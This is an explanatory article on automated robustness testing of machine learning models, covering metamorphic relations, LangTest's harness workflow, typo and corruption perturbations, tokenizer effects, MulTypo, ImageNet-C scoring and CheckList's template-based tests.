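# Automated Robustness Testing of Machine Learning Models: Test Generation, Curated Datasets and Comparison Across Versions

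## What a robustness test is and how a library runs one

Robustness testing means changing a machine learning model's input in ways that should not affect the answer, and checking whether the answer stays right. It borrows from ordinary software testing, where programmers keep a collection of inputs with known correct results and rerun it after every change to the code. A trained model has little code to inspect and its behaviour comes from the examples in its training data, so the surest way to find out how it handles a misspelt sentence is to test it on one. Since about 2018, researchers and companies have released open-source libraries that generate thousands of these inputs, run them through a model and count the failures.

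Many of the models tested are classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, a classifier might label a film review as positive, negative or neutral. Others are language models, which generate text and can answer questions, summarise documents or, with suitable instructions, classify inputs.

The product page for John Snow Labs' *LangTest*, one of these libraries, gives an example of a small change that alters a model's prediction. A sentiment classifier labels "This movie was beyond horrible" NEGATIVE. When two words are misspelled, as in "This movie wsa beyond hroieble", the label changes to NEUTRAL, though a human reader would still understand that the reviewer hated the film.

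This pair of sentences illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The scrambling is a perturbation, a defined edit to an input. It is meaning-preserving because a person can still read the sentence and the correct answer stays the same. A test case is the scrambled sentence together with the rule that its label must match the original's. A test suite is a saved set of test cases that someone can run again on another model, and a harness is the program that feeds the cases to a model, collects the outputs and scores them. The oracle is whatever decides that NEUTRAL is wrong here. Robustness is how well a model keeps its correct behaviour under such changes.

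Accuracy on a clean test set, the usual measure of a classifier, cannot detect this failure. Accuracy is the share of labelled examples that the model gets right, and the test set contains each example only once, in the form in which it was collected. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 typo-free reviews correctly, its accuracy is 90% whether all 900 would still be labelled correctly after a typo or only half would. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can therefore differ widely in robustness. John Snow Labs' *Beyond Accuracy* gives a real example, a small English model for named entity recognition, the task of finding the people, places and organisations in a text. When the company put a sentence into capitals, the model no longer marked "JEFF BEZOS" as a person or "AMAZON" as an organisation. In lower case, it missed "amazon" again. A test set of normally capitalised prose would not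 have revealed these errors.

### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

The film review is easy to judge because a person has looked at it, but nobody has looked at a hundred thousand scrambled reviews. Software testers call the difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones the oracle problem. Paying people to label every input is impractical for language models, for three reasons given by Terragni (2026) in *From Untestable to Testable*. Failures are sparse and depend on phrasing, so real confidence may take millions of inputs. A team that adopts a ready-trained model has usually never assembled labelled data for training, so it has none left over for testing. And where the output is free text with several acceptable answers, annotators may disagree about what is correct. The labels are the expensive part, because text to test on costs almost nothing, as *LLMORPH* (2026), a description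 of a testing tool from Terragni's group, points out.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way around the problem for conventional programs. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, checking that a route is the shortest is nearly impossible. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. So the tester runs the program twice, with the endpoints swapped, and compares the results. If the distances differ, the tester knows the program has a bug without knowing the true distance.

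Chen and colleagues also wanted to learn more from tests that a program had already passed. Their example is a faulty search routine that correctly returns position 6 when it looks for 25 in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. Searches for the neighbours, 18 and 40, should then return positions 5 and 7. The routine finds neither, because an error in one line makes it skip an entry each time it moves to the right half of the list.

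A rule of this kind, linking the outputs for related inputs, is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication, which for two inputs reads

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the model, x₁ is the source input and x₂ is the follow-up input that the tester derives from it. The test reports a fault when the input relation Rᵢ holds but the output relation Rₒ does not. For the film review, Rᵢ is "x₂ is x₁ with typos" and Rₒ is "f(x₁) = f(x₂)". A metamorphic test in which the output must stay the same is an invariance test, and invariance tests make up much of what robustness libraries run. With a language model, the input also includes an instruction, such as a request to classify the text. Cho and colleagues hold the instruction fixed and edit only the text, so that a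 changed instruction cannot be the cause of a changed answer.

Some relations require the output to change. Adding a "not" to a review should change the predicted sentiment, and swapping the names in a statement that one person is another's parent should reverse the relationship a model extracts. Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that specified relations for language tasks, and collected 191 distinct ones. The most common requirement is that the output stay the same, and the next most common is that it differ.

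This method saves work because a relation, once written, can serve as the oracle for any number of automatically generated pairs. Cho and colleagues built 36 of their relations into a tool and ran about 560,000 tests on three models: a 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and a fine-tuned Mixtral called Hermes 2. On average, 18% of the tests failed. The fail rate was 21% for keyboard typos and ranged from zero to 80% across single relations. The figures are now only of historical interest because the models are old, but the method does not depend on those models.

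Tests that work without labels can miss errors, though. A classifier that returns NEGATIVE for every input passes every invariance test, because agreement between two outputs is evidence of stability even when both are wrong. Cho and colleagues compared the two approaches by running their metamorphic tests on labelled datasets. Checking against labels caught more faults overall, while the metamorphic tests found 11% of the failures that the labels had missed.

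A failed test also does not identify which output is wrong. In one of their examples, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral" at first, but after a paraphrase it answered "entailment", meaning that the sentence did follow. The test flagged the pair, but the researchers had to read the sentences themselves to establish that the first answer was right.

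Some reported failures are not the model's fault, because a paraphrase can shift the meaning, or two differently worded answers can both be acceptable. Cho and colleagues checked 937 reported failures by hand and judged about 60% of them genuine. If that sample is typical, an 18% fail rate means roughly 11% real faults, which is still a lot for edits that mostly should not matter.

### A run in LangTest, step by step

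LangTest lets a user run a robustness test in a few lines of Python. The user creates a `Harness` object, then calls `generate()`, `run()` and `report()` on it. John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company, first released the library as NLP Test.

To create the harness, the user chooses a task, a model and some data. The task might be entity recognition, text classification or question answering. The user specifies the model by its name and source, such as the model-sharing site Hugging Face or OpenAI's paid service. A configuration lists the tests to run and sets a minimum pass rate for each, which is the share of the test's cases that must pass for the model to pass the test. *Recent Releases of langtest*, a collection of release notes on the software index Ecosyste.ms, includes a configuration that sets up Llama 3.1 to answer yes-or-no questions. Its default minimum is 50%, but it requires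 80% on tests that put text in capitals, add misreadings typical of scanned documents, or insert stray tabs. At this stage the harness holds only the settings and the source data.

`generate()` builds a table with one row per test case. In an example from John Snow Labs' *Building Responsible Language Models with the LangTest Library*, the source sentence is "I live in Berlin." One row removes the full stop, another puts everything in lower case, a third misspells "live" as "liive" and a fourth adds a hashtag at the end. Each row stores the type of test, the edited sentence and the expected result, which here is that Berlin is a location. Because the table is an ordinary Python data frame, a user can edit it directly or export it to a spreadsheet so that a colleague who does not program can delete the bad rows.

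A person should review generated test cases before the library runs them. John Snow Labs puts the automated share of the work at 80% and gives an example of why the rest is needed. A test that swaps country names can turn "Paris is the Capital of France" into "Paris is the Capital of Sudan". A fake-news detector should change its verdict, because the new sentence is false, but the unedited test case would count the change as a failure.

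`run()` puts every row through the model and adds the actual result and a pass or fail. John Snow Labs' *LangTest*, which documents the tool's use in Generative AI Lab, the company's application for annotating text and training models, defines the expected result as the model's own output on the original sentence. The actual result is its output on the edited sentence, and the row passes if the two match. A model that overlooks Berlin both with and without the typo therefore passes that row. The pass rate for such a test measures consistency, so judging whether the model is good also requires an accuracy figure.

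Exact matching works well for labels but poorly for free-text answers, because it treats "Paris" and "It is Paris" as different answers. Several of the question-answering configurations in the release notes therefore use an LLM judge, another language model (often GPT-4o mini) that evaluates whether an answer is acceptable. This lets the library test more, but the judge's errors also affect the score.

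`report()` groups the rows by type of test. In a sample report from John Snow Labs, removing punctuation produced 45 fails and 252 passes, a pass rate of 85% against a minimum of 75%, so the model passed that test. The product page shows a typo test with a pass rate of 50% against a minimum of 65%, so the model failed. The summary includes only the counts, rates and verdict for each type. To find out what went wrong, a reader needs the row-by-row results, which are kept separately and include the original text, the edited text and both outputs.

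The last step is to save the harness. LangTest writes it, including the table, to a set of files. A later call loads those files with a different model and runs the same cases again. If LangTest regenerated the cases for each model, differences in the results could come from random variation in the edits as well as from the models. John Snow Labs warns against training on the saved suite, because a model that has already seen the cases will score better on them without being more robust.

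John Snow Labs has published a complete run on two systems that pick out drug names, doses and frequencies from clinical notes. It ran the same tests on both: four for accuracy and twelve for robustness, which ranged from capitals and slang to simulated speech-recognition errors and had a minimum pass rate of 70%. ner_posology scored higher than med7 on most of the robustness tests and passed every accuracy test, while med7 failed tests of precision (how many of the items it marked were right) and recall (how many of the right items it marked). The company makes both ner_posology and the library, and it wrote up the comparison itself, so the article is more useful as an example of how to run the tests than as evidence of which system is better.

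### The main open-source libraries

LangTest applies a menu of fixed edits to the user's own data. Other libraries fill in sentence templates, search for the edit that lowers the model's performance the most, or collect difficult examples that already exist.

| Library | What it tests | Where its test cases come from | Current release, or year of first publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangTest | Text classifiers, entity recognisers, language models | Fixed edits to the user's data; bundled datasets | 2.8.0 |
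| Giskard | Agents and other systems built on language models | Scenarios that the user writes; hostile prompts generated from a description of the system | 3.0.1 |
| CheckList | Text models, one linguistic ability at a time | Templates filled from word lists; edits to existing text | 2020 |
| TextAttack | Text models, mainly classifiers | A search for edits that change the model's output | 2020 |
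| Robustness Gym | Text models | Subsets of existing data, edits, attacks and ready-made test sets | 2021 |
| TextFlint | Text models, in English and Chinese | General and task-specific edits, subsets, attacks | 2021 |
| PromptBench | Language models given altered prompts | Edits to the instruction, from typos to rewording | 2023 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Models of images, tables, audio and text | Attack algorithms that compute damaging inputs | 2018 |
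| RobustBench | Image classifiers | A standard set of attacks; collections of corrupted images | 2020 |

LangTest has kept growing, and its package page, Pacific AI's *LangTest*, lists more than 60 types of test. Pacific AI now owns the code repository, according to Ecosyste.ms.

Giskard is also active, but it now focuses on agents, meaning language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Giskard's *Evals, Red Teaming and Test Generation for Agentic Systems* presents version 3 as a library rebuilt for agents. Version 2 could automatically scan a conventional model and a dataset for robustness problems, but the developers do not plan to bring that scan to version 3. A user can still connect an ordinary classifier to version 3 and write checks for it, or install version 2, though Giskard no longer updates the documentation for the old scans of text, tables and images. A Giskard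 tutorial on classifier robustness is probably about version 2.

The other seven date from 2018 to 2023, and most came from research papers. Such code can stop working with current Python packages once its authors stop maintaining it, so the date of the last release is worth checking before building on it.

*A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models* (Hudson, Jit and colleagues, 2024) compared five popular open-source tools with a map of the topics that testing researchers study, and concluded that the tools covered "only a small portion" of them. All five offered oracles and tests of correctness, but none could choose which tests to run first or skip redundant ones, even though every call to a large model costs money. The comparison relied on a single GitHub search in March 2024 and on the tools' documentation, and the field has changed considerably since, so it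 is hard to say how much testing research such tools now include. The paper also reviewed a popular collection of 76 benchmarks for language models, of which 74 tested correctness and one tested robustness.

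## Fixed edits to text and images

A fixed edit is a rule that a library applies in the same way to every input, whatever model is under test. A programmer might decide in advance to swap letters for their neighbours on the keyboard or to put everything in capitals. Many of LangTest's robustness tests are fixed edits. The configuration in John Snow Labs' *Robustness Testing of LLM Models Using LangTest in Databricks* lists five of them: typos, scanning errors, speech-recognition errors, slang and capitals. The rules are short, and their settings largely determine how hard the test is.

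### How the text edits work

Simulating keyboard typos requires only a table of neighbouring keys. QSTN, a Python package with functions for perturbing prompts, lists q, w, s and z as the neighbours of "a". Each letter has a probability, 0.1 by default, of being replaced by one of its neighbours. The equivalent function in TextAttack can leave the first and last letters of each word unchanged, which keeps the word easier to recognise.

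Tests can imitate scanning errors by swapping characters according to a table of those that optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns scanned pages into text, tends to confuse. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) gives the letter "l" and the digit "1" as one such pair, and "rn" and "m" as another. Tests can imitate speech-recognition errors by replacing a word with one that sounds like it, such as "their" for "there".

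Other edits give the same result every time. The functions for upper case, lower case and punctuation removal in Giskard's *Transformation functions* therefore have no strength setting. The function that removes accents has one, but at its default of 1.0 it removes every accent. Spacing edits insert extra spaces or tabs, or delete a space so that two words run together.

Slang and synonym edits replace a word with an informal or equivalent term from a list. A simple lookup ignores context, so these edits need more checking than typos do. *Perturbations*, the documentation for the edits in the testing tool H2O Sonar, also lists stray commas and a swap of y and z, whose positions are swapped between English and German keyboards. Some of the tool's other edits, such as replacing words with antonyms, are meant to change the meaning, so they do not belong in an invariance test.

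The main setting for random edits is a rate. Giskard's default is 0.05 for its general typo function and 0.1 for its keyboard version. Even a low rate per letter can affect many words; at QSTN's default of 0.1, about 41% of five-letter words contain an error (1 − 0.9⁵). LangCheck, a library for testing applications built on language models, sets its scanning errors as a share of the characters in each token, again 0.1 by default, and lets the user cap the number of characters and words affected. Two tools set to "10%" can therefore produce very different texts, so a reported pass rate means little without the tool and its settings.

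Random edits also depend on a seed, the number from which a random-number generator starts. The same text, settings and seed give the same typos. Giskard's typo function uses the seed 1729 unless the user changes it. QSTN's keyboard function has no seed setting, so the user has to set the seed of Python's own generator first.

The random seed matters less as the number of test cases grows. When Tao and colleagues averaged over more than 1,000 inputs, changing the seed moved their overall results by less than 0.3%. With only 50 sentence pairs, it moved them by about 7%. For a single case, the seed can determine the result, because one seed may scramble "horrible" and another may scramble "movie". A fair comparison of two models therefore reuses a saved test suite.

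H2O Sonar includes one "edit" that returns the text unchanged. It serves as a control because some language models generate text partly at random, so their answers can vary even when the input does not. If 3% of answers change when the text is left unchanged and 5% change when a typo is added, randomness accounts for most of the changes seen with the typo.

### Why one wrong letter can change the answer

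A person can easily read a misspelling such as "hroieble", but most language models never receive the letters. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each one a number. The model uses that number to look up a vector (a list of numbers learned in training) and computes everything else from these vectors.

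Developers build the vocabulary from a large collection of text, as Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *TokSuite*. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts from small units and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens and rare words as several. Most misspellings are rare, so they are split into several tokens, though one as common as "teh" may get its own if the collection includes enough unedited web pages.

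Martial and Xiao, in *Giskard Bot*, an article on Giskard's automatic scanner, follow a short phrase through this process before and after two slips of the finger:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| I love HuggingFace | I · love · H · ugging · Face |
| I lpve HiggingFace | I · lp · ve · H · ig · ging · Face |

Two wrong letters have replaced two tokens with four. For a sentiment classifier, the loss of "love" matters most, because that token's vector reflects all the training sentences that contained the word. The fragments "lp" and "ve" come mostly from unrelated words. Many typos do no harm because the model can often infer the intended word from the context, but it must do so from different inputs.

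Tao and colleagues compared how much changing characters and deleting words affect a text's tokens. With 10% of the text corrupted, changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, depending on the tokenizer, while deleting a word altered 1.0 to 1.7. At the same corruption rate, character errors changed the token sequence four to ten times as much overall.

They then tested nine embedding models, which turn sentences into vectors so that a program can compare their meanings. All nine kept 87% to 89% of their original score on a sentence-similarity task when 10% of words were missing, but only 51% to 63% when 10% of characters were wrong. A result for missing words may therefore carry over from one model to another, but a typo result is much less likely to, so a tester has to run typo tests on each model. The number of altered tokens only partly explains the difference between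 the two kinds of edit. When both altered the same number of tokens, deleting a word moved the sentence's vector about three times as far as a typo did, presumably because it removed content.

If splitting into fragments is the problem, a model that takes single characters as input should do better. Tao and colleagues trained one such model, CANINE, in the same way as three ordinary ones. When 10% of characters were wrong, CANINE kept 70% of its score, while the others kept 53% on average. When words were missing, all four models did about equally well.

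To isolate the tokenizer's effect on language models, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each. The models had the same design, starting values and mix of training text, but each had a different tokenizer. The researchers started with 40 simple questions that most of the models could answer, such as what the capital of France is. Native speakers translated these into Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish and wrote variants with realistic errors and changes of style. A smaller set covered arithmetic and science.

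On average, the models lost 24% of their original accuracy on the variants, with losses ranging from 17% to 27% depending on the tokenizer. The model using TokenMonster, which has a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens drawn from English text, lost the least, but it was also less accurate on the original questions. The researchers suspect that TokenMonster did well because it tends to split a word the same way wherever the word occurs, whereas many tokenizers treat "hello" with a space before it and "hello" without one as unrelated tokens.

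Typos, scanning errors, spacing errors and similar noise reduced performance by 15% in English and 21% in the other languages. For example, a misplaced space in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (number of days) made the Llama 3.2 tokenizer produce "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", none of which matches either original word. With the tokenizer that works on single bytes, the drops were 14% and 18%, only slightly smaller than average, so small units seem to help less with errors that people make than with random letters.

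Decorative characters, such as letters in circles, reduced performance the most, by 53% on average. The model with the XGLM tokenizer lost only 11% because that tokenizer first converts such characters to plain ones. The drawback is that the model can never write decorative characters.

### Giskard's scan of popular classifiers

Martial and Xiao ran Giskard's scanner on what they describe as the ten most popular English text classifiers on Hugging Face, although their table lists 11. Nine of the 11 were sensitive to typos. The most popular was a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a compact language model, and a few typos per sentence changed 13% of its predictions. In one case, typos changed the prediction for a mildly positive sentence from 96% positive to 99% negative, although a human reader would easily understand the misspelt version.

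Here, "sensitive" means that the scanner reported a problem. According to Giskard's *Tabular & NLP Detectors*, it edits a sample of texts and reports a problem if the share of predictions that change (the fail rate) exceeds a threshold. A different threshold could have changed the count of nine. Like any invariance test, the scan does not check which prediction was right, so the 13% may include some predictions that went from wrong to right, and the classifier's accuracy probably fell by less than that.

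The article is undated, and the models it tests are small classifiers that predate today's large language models, so its figures are best read as history. They still show what an automatic test that takes little effort can find in widely used software. Martial and Xiao also acknowledge false alarms. For instance, putting a tweet in capitals can turn surprise into anger, so a classifier of offensive tweets may be right to change its answer.

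### MulTypo: typos modelled on human typing

Random letter swaps imitate typing errors only crudely. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a more careful imitation that covers 12 languages and their keyboards. The work appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026 as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), along with a Python package.

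MulTypo multiplies the number of words by a typo rate to decide how many typos to make, so a 100-word passage at 10% gets ten. It then repeats three random choices until it has made that many. QSTN's default would put about 50 typos into the same passage if the words averaged five letters.

The program first chooses a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, because long words contain more typos. A nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely to be chosen as a four-letter one. Each time the program picks a word, it halves that word's weight so that errors spread out. It leaves numbers unchanged, whether written as digits or words, because changing "three" could change the right answer to a maths problem.

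The next step is to choose a position, using a weight for each letter. The first letter has a weight of zero because people rarely mistype it. The weights rise steadily from 0.1 for the second letter to 0.2 for the last.

Finally, the program picks one of four kinds of error. It inserts an extra letter with a probability of 15.25%, and replaces a letter, deletes one or swaps two adjacent letters with a probability of 28.25% each. A replacement comes from the key immediately to the left or right of the correct one, as in "ideaa" for "ideas". The program swaps only letters typed with different hands, because these errors happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. It can turn "furiously" into "furioulsy", since the left hand types s and the right hand types l.

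To check whether MulTypo's errors looked human, Liu and colleagues asked at least 15 people in each of seven languages to judge 30 sentences. Half came from MulTypo and half from a simple generator that made the same four kinds of error but ignored the keyboard layout. On average, English readers found 10 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with fewer than 5 of the others. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic, where the two scored about the same.

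When Liu and colleagues tested a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on both kinds of typo, the simple generator's typos harmed performance more, possibly because the model's training text contained many real typos. The gap was statistically significant at every typo rate for reading comprehension and maths, though not for two other tasks. A test that uses random letter swaps therefore probably exaggerates the harm that ordinary typing errors do.

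The main experiment covered 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with one to 13 billion parameters. The researchers added typos to the questions and passages but not to the instructions. The effect depended strongly on the task. At a 10% typo rate, the Qwen models' average score barely moved when they had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, but it fell from just over 50% to about 45% on reading comprehension. Scores on maths word problems fell further as the typo rate rose, and the Gemma models fine-tuned to follow instructions dropped from about 48% to 33% at a rate of 40%. One wrong word can spoil a calculation with several steps, while a choice between three labels leaves more room for error. The researchers also cut off the maths answers at 200 tokens, which is short for a worked solution, so even the scores on clean text may understate what the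 models could do.

Larger models usually lost less. At the 10% rate, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%. The OLMo models showed a similar pattern, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of three sizes with the same tokenizer and found that size generally made little difference to robustness, except against noise such as typos. This exception fits the Gemma and OLMo results.

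The table shows the share of its original score that each family lost at a 10% typo rate, averaged over tasks. A negative number means the score rose.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
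| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that English is the most robust language and that languages in less common scripts suffer more. English was the most robust in the Gemma and OLMo columns, but four languages did better in the Qwen column. Typos are also unlikely to have caused Gemma's apparent improvement in English, so differences of a couple of percentage points are probably noise. Not all the languages were tested on the same tasks, either. Greek had no maths problems, the most fragile task, and Bengali had no sentence-inference problems, the most robust one, so part of the gap between Greek and Bengali comes from the mix of tasks. The losses in Hindi are better evidence that less common scripts suffer more, because Hindi was tested on all five tasks, as English was, and lost more than English in every model family.

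The results apply to physical keyboards. Typing on a phone involves different errors and automatic correction. Chinese users usually type the sound of a word and pick the characters from a menu, and MulTypo does not simulate this.

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

For images, the standard set of fixed edits dates from 2019. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and damaged them in 15 ways. They called the result ImageNet-C. The damage falls into four groups:

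- noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of the collection. Some corruptions include random variation, so no two images have the same fog. Anyone can download the finished images, so researchers can test every classifier on the same ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on them.

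Averaging the 75 error rates would give a poor summary, because some corruptions are much harder than others. Thick fog can hide an object that a change of brightness leaves in plain view. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a classifier's errors by those of a fixed reference, AlexNet, an early neural network for images. For a classifier f and a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = [E₁(f, c) + … + E₅(f, c)] ÷ [E₁(AlexNet, c) + … + E₅(AlexNet, c)]

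where Eₛ is the percentage of images that the classifier gets wrong at severity s. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

Here is a calculation for fog with invented numbers:

| Error rate at severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier | 36% | 45% | 56% | 66% | 77% | 280 |
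| AlexNet | 65% | 74% | 82% | 88% | 91% | 400 |

The corruption error is 280 ÷ 400, or 70%. The new classifier makes 30% fewer errors in fog than AlexNet does.

But it may just be a better classifier in all conditions. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative corruption error, which subtracts each classifier's error on clean images before dividing. Suppose the clean errors are 24% for the new classifier and 44% for AlexNet. Over five severities, fog adds 280 − 5 × 24 = 160 points of error to the new classifier and 400 − 5 × 44 = 180 to AlexNet. The relative corruption error is 160 ÷ 180, or 89%, so fog adds almost as much error to the new classifier as to AlexNet.

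Real models showed a similar pattern. ResNet-50 had an error of 23.9% on clean images, against AlexNet's 43.5%, and its mCE was 76.7%. On the relative measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNet family. The newer networks made fewer errors on damaged images mainly because they made fewer errors on all images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, which works as an invariance test. It consists of short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame, for instance by sliding one pixel to the side. The score is based on how often the predicted label changes within a sequence.

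### Overlays, masks and vision-language models

LangTest applies the same approach to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. According to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms, version 2.5.0 added nine image tests. Two of them shift or slant the picture. The others overlay black spots, layers of masking, a watermark, a caption, or random text, lines or polygons. Users can set details such as the colour and opacity of the text, and the example in the notes uses a greyish green at 80% opacity with a minimum pass rate of 50%. Any of these edits can hide the detail the question is about, which makes the test unfair.

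*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open vision-language models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on a much larger set of edits. It used 42 corruptions at three severities each and seven that are either on or off, such as turning the image upside down, for a total of 133 settings. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly tests whether a model can see what is in a picture, and MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions from academic subjects. The main results are averages over the nine models that answered directly, without a separate reasoning mode.

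How bad an image looked to a person was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the models lost. On MMBench, a strong reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, while a light frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. The heaviest JPEG compression reduced the accuracy of the Qwen and InternVL models by less than one point. The most damaging edit was "upsample", which resizes the image. At its highest setting, it lowered every model's accuracy by between 26 and 34 points.

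Overlays like those LangTest applies did less harm. At the lowest setting, a watermark lowered the largest Qwen model's MMBench score by about one point, and overlaid text lowered the Gemma model's by about two. Covering the centre of the image at the highest setting lowered one Molmo model's score by nine points.

Saxena and colleagues suspect that resizing and glass blur are so damaging because these models cut an image into small patches before processing it, and these edits disturb the structure within each patch. This would be a visual counterpart of the tokenizer problem, but they did not test the explanation directly. For the Qwen models, light glass blur lowered scores by 7.0 points and heavy glass blur by only 4.1, so the labels "low" and "high" may not match the blur's actual severity. Some edits can also change the correct answer. Turning an image upside down lowered scores by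 10.3 points, but it also changes the answer to a question about what is above or below something.

A model can also lose little accuracy on damaged images because it barely uses them, so a small drop is good evidence of robustness only if the model needed the image. Saxena and colleagues checked for this by removing the images. Accuracy fell by 46.7 percentage points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where the models could often choose an answer from the text alone. The smallest Qwen model did slightly better on average with damaged MMMU-Pro images than with clean ones, but chance could account for this, since one percentage point is only about five of the 532 questions.

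The study also reports mean corruption errors, but it replaces AlexNet with new reference models. On MMBench the reference is Gemma 3 12B, and the largest Qwen model has a mean corruption error of 62.9%. This cannot be compared with ResNet-50's 76.7% on ImageNet-C, because the images, task and reference model all differ.

Corruption can make some answers right and others wrong, but an accuracy score shows only the net change. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on 19 corruptions at five severities and found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy. Some wrong answers became right by luck, while the probabilities the models assigned to the options became less reliable. They deliberately chose images for which predictions responded to corruption, so their results do not show how common the effect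 is.

### What a fixed edit does not look for

Each fixed edit tests one kind of change, and a good result on one is weak evidence of good results on the others. The XGLM tokenizer that handled decorative characters well was among the worst with altered accents. When Tao and colleagues trained an embedding model on text with wrong characters, it got better at handling them but no better at handling missing words.

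Even for a single kind of change, a fixed edit measures typical behaviour. Hendrycks and Dietterich express the difference in two formulas. In both, f is the classifier, x an image and y its correct label, and P is the probability of a correct answer over the images. Robustness to common corruptions is an average over corruptions c, weighted by how often they occur:

average over c of P(f(c(x)) = y)

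Adversarial robustness is a minimum over all changes δ (delta) smaller than some limit b, with the change tailored to the classifier:

minimum over δ, with size of δ < b, of P(f(x + δ) = y)

Suppose a short review has 40 letters, each with two neighbours on the keyboard, and four of the 80 possible one-letter typos change the classifier's answer. A test that picks one typo at random will pass 95% of the time. That figure is right for a customer who types carelessly, but someone who wants to get an abusive review past a filter can try all 80 typos and find one that works. TextAttack's keyboard function has a setting that returns every possible swap instead of one random swap, and a search algorithm can then try each of them on the model.

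## Test cases from templates and from language models

A fixed edit can test only what an existing sentence contains. If few of a company's customer reviews include a negation, adding typos to them reveals little about how a classifier handles "not". Testing that requires new sentences. One person can produce hundreds at a time with templates, and since about 2022 language models have generated much of this text.

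### CheckList's grid of abilities and tests

CheckList is both a way of planning tests and a Python library for producing them. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), who introduced it in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, ask the tester to draw up a grid. Each row is a language ability that the task requires. They suggest starting with ten: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos and irrelevant additions, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, pronouns, who did what to whom, and logic. The columns are three types of test, shown here for a sentiment classifier:

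| Type of test | Example | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I didn't love the food." | Negative |
| Invariance | A tweet to an airline, with "San Jose" changed to "Denver" | The same label as before |
| Directional expectation | A tweet to an airline, with "You are lame." added | Sentiment no more positive than before |

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers, like a unit test in ordinary programming. The other two types, invariance and directional tests, are metamorphic tests and allow some tolerance. An invariance case fails only if the label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1, and a directional case fails only if the score moves the wrong way by more than 0.1.

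Templates supply the examples. One of CheckList's is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." Suppose the word lists are as follows:

- NEGATION: didn't, can't say I
- POS_VERB: love, like
- THING: food, flight, service

The library generates every combination of entries, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service". The tester labels the template "negative" once, and the label applies to all 12 cases. Adding slots quickly increases the number of sentences. *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example template with six slots, which yields 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 864 sentences, including "I can't say, given my history with airplanes, that we recommend this pilot". But all 864 have the same structure, so they provide much less evidence than 864 sentences from different writers would.

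CheckList can help fill the lists by blanking out a word and using RoBERTa, a language model that predicts missing words, to generate candidates. For "I really ___ the flight", RoBERTa generates "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative.

### What CheckList found in 2019

Ribeiro and colleagues ran their tests on the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa after training both to classify film reviews. The table gives some of the fail rates, in per cent.

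| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
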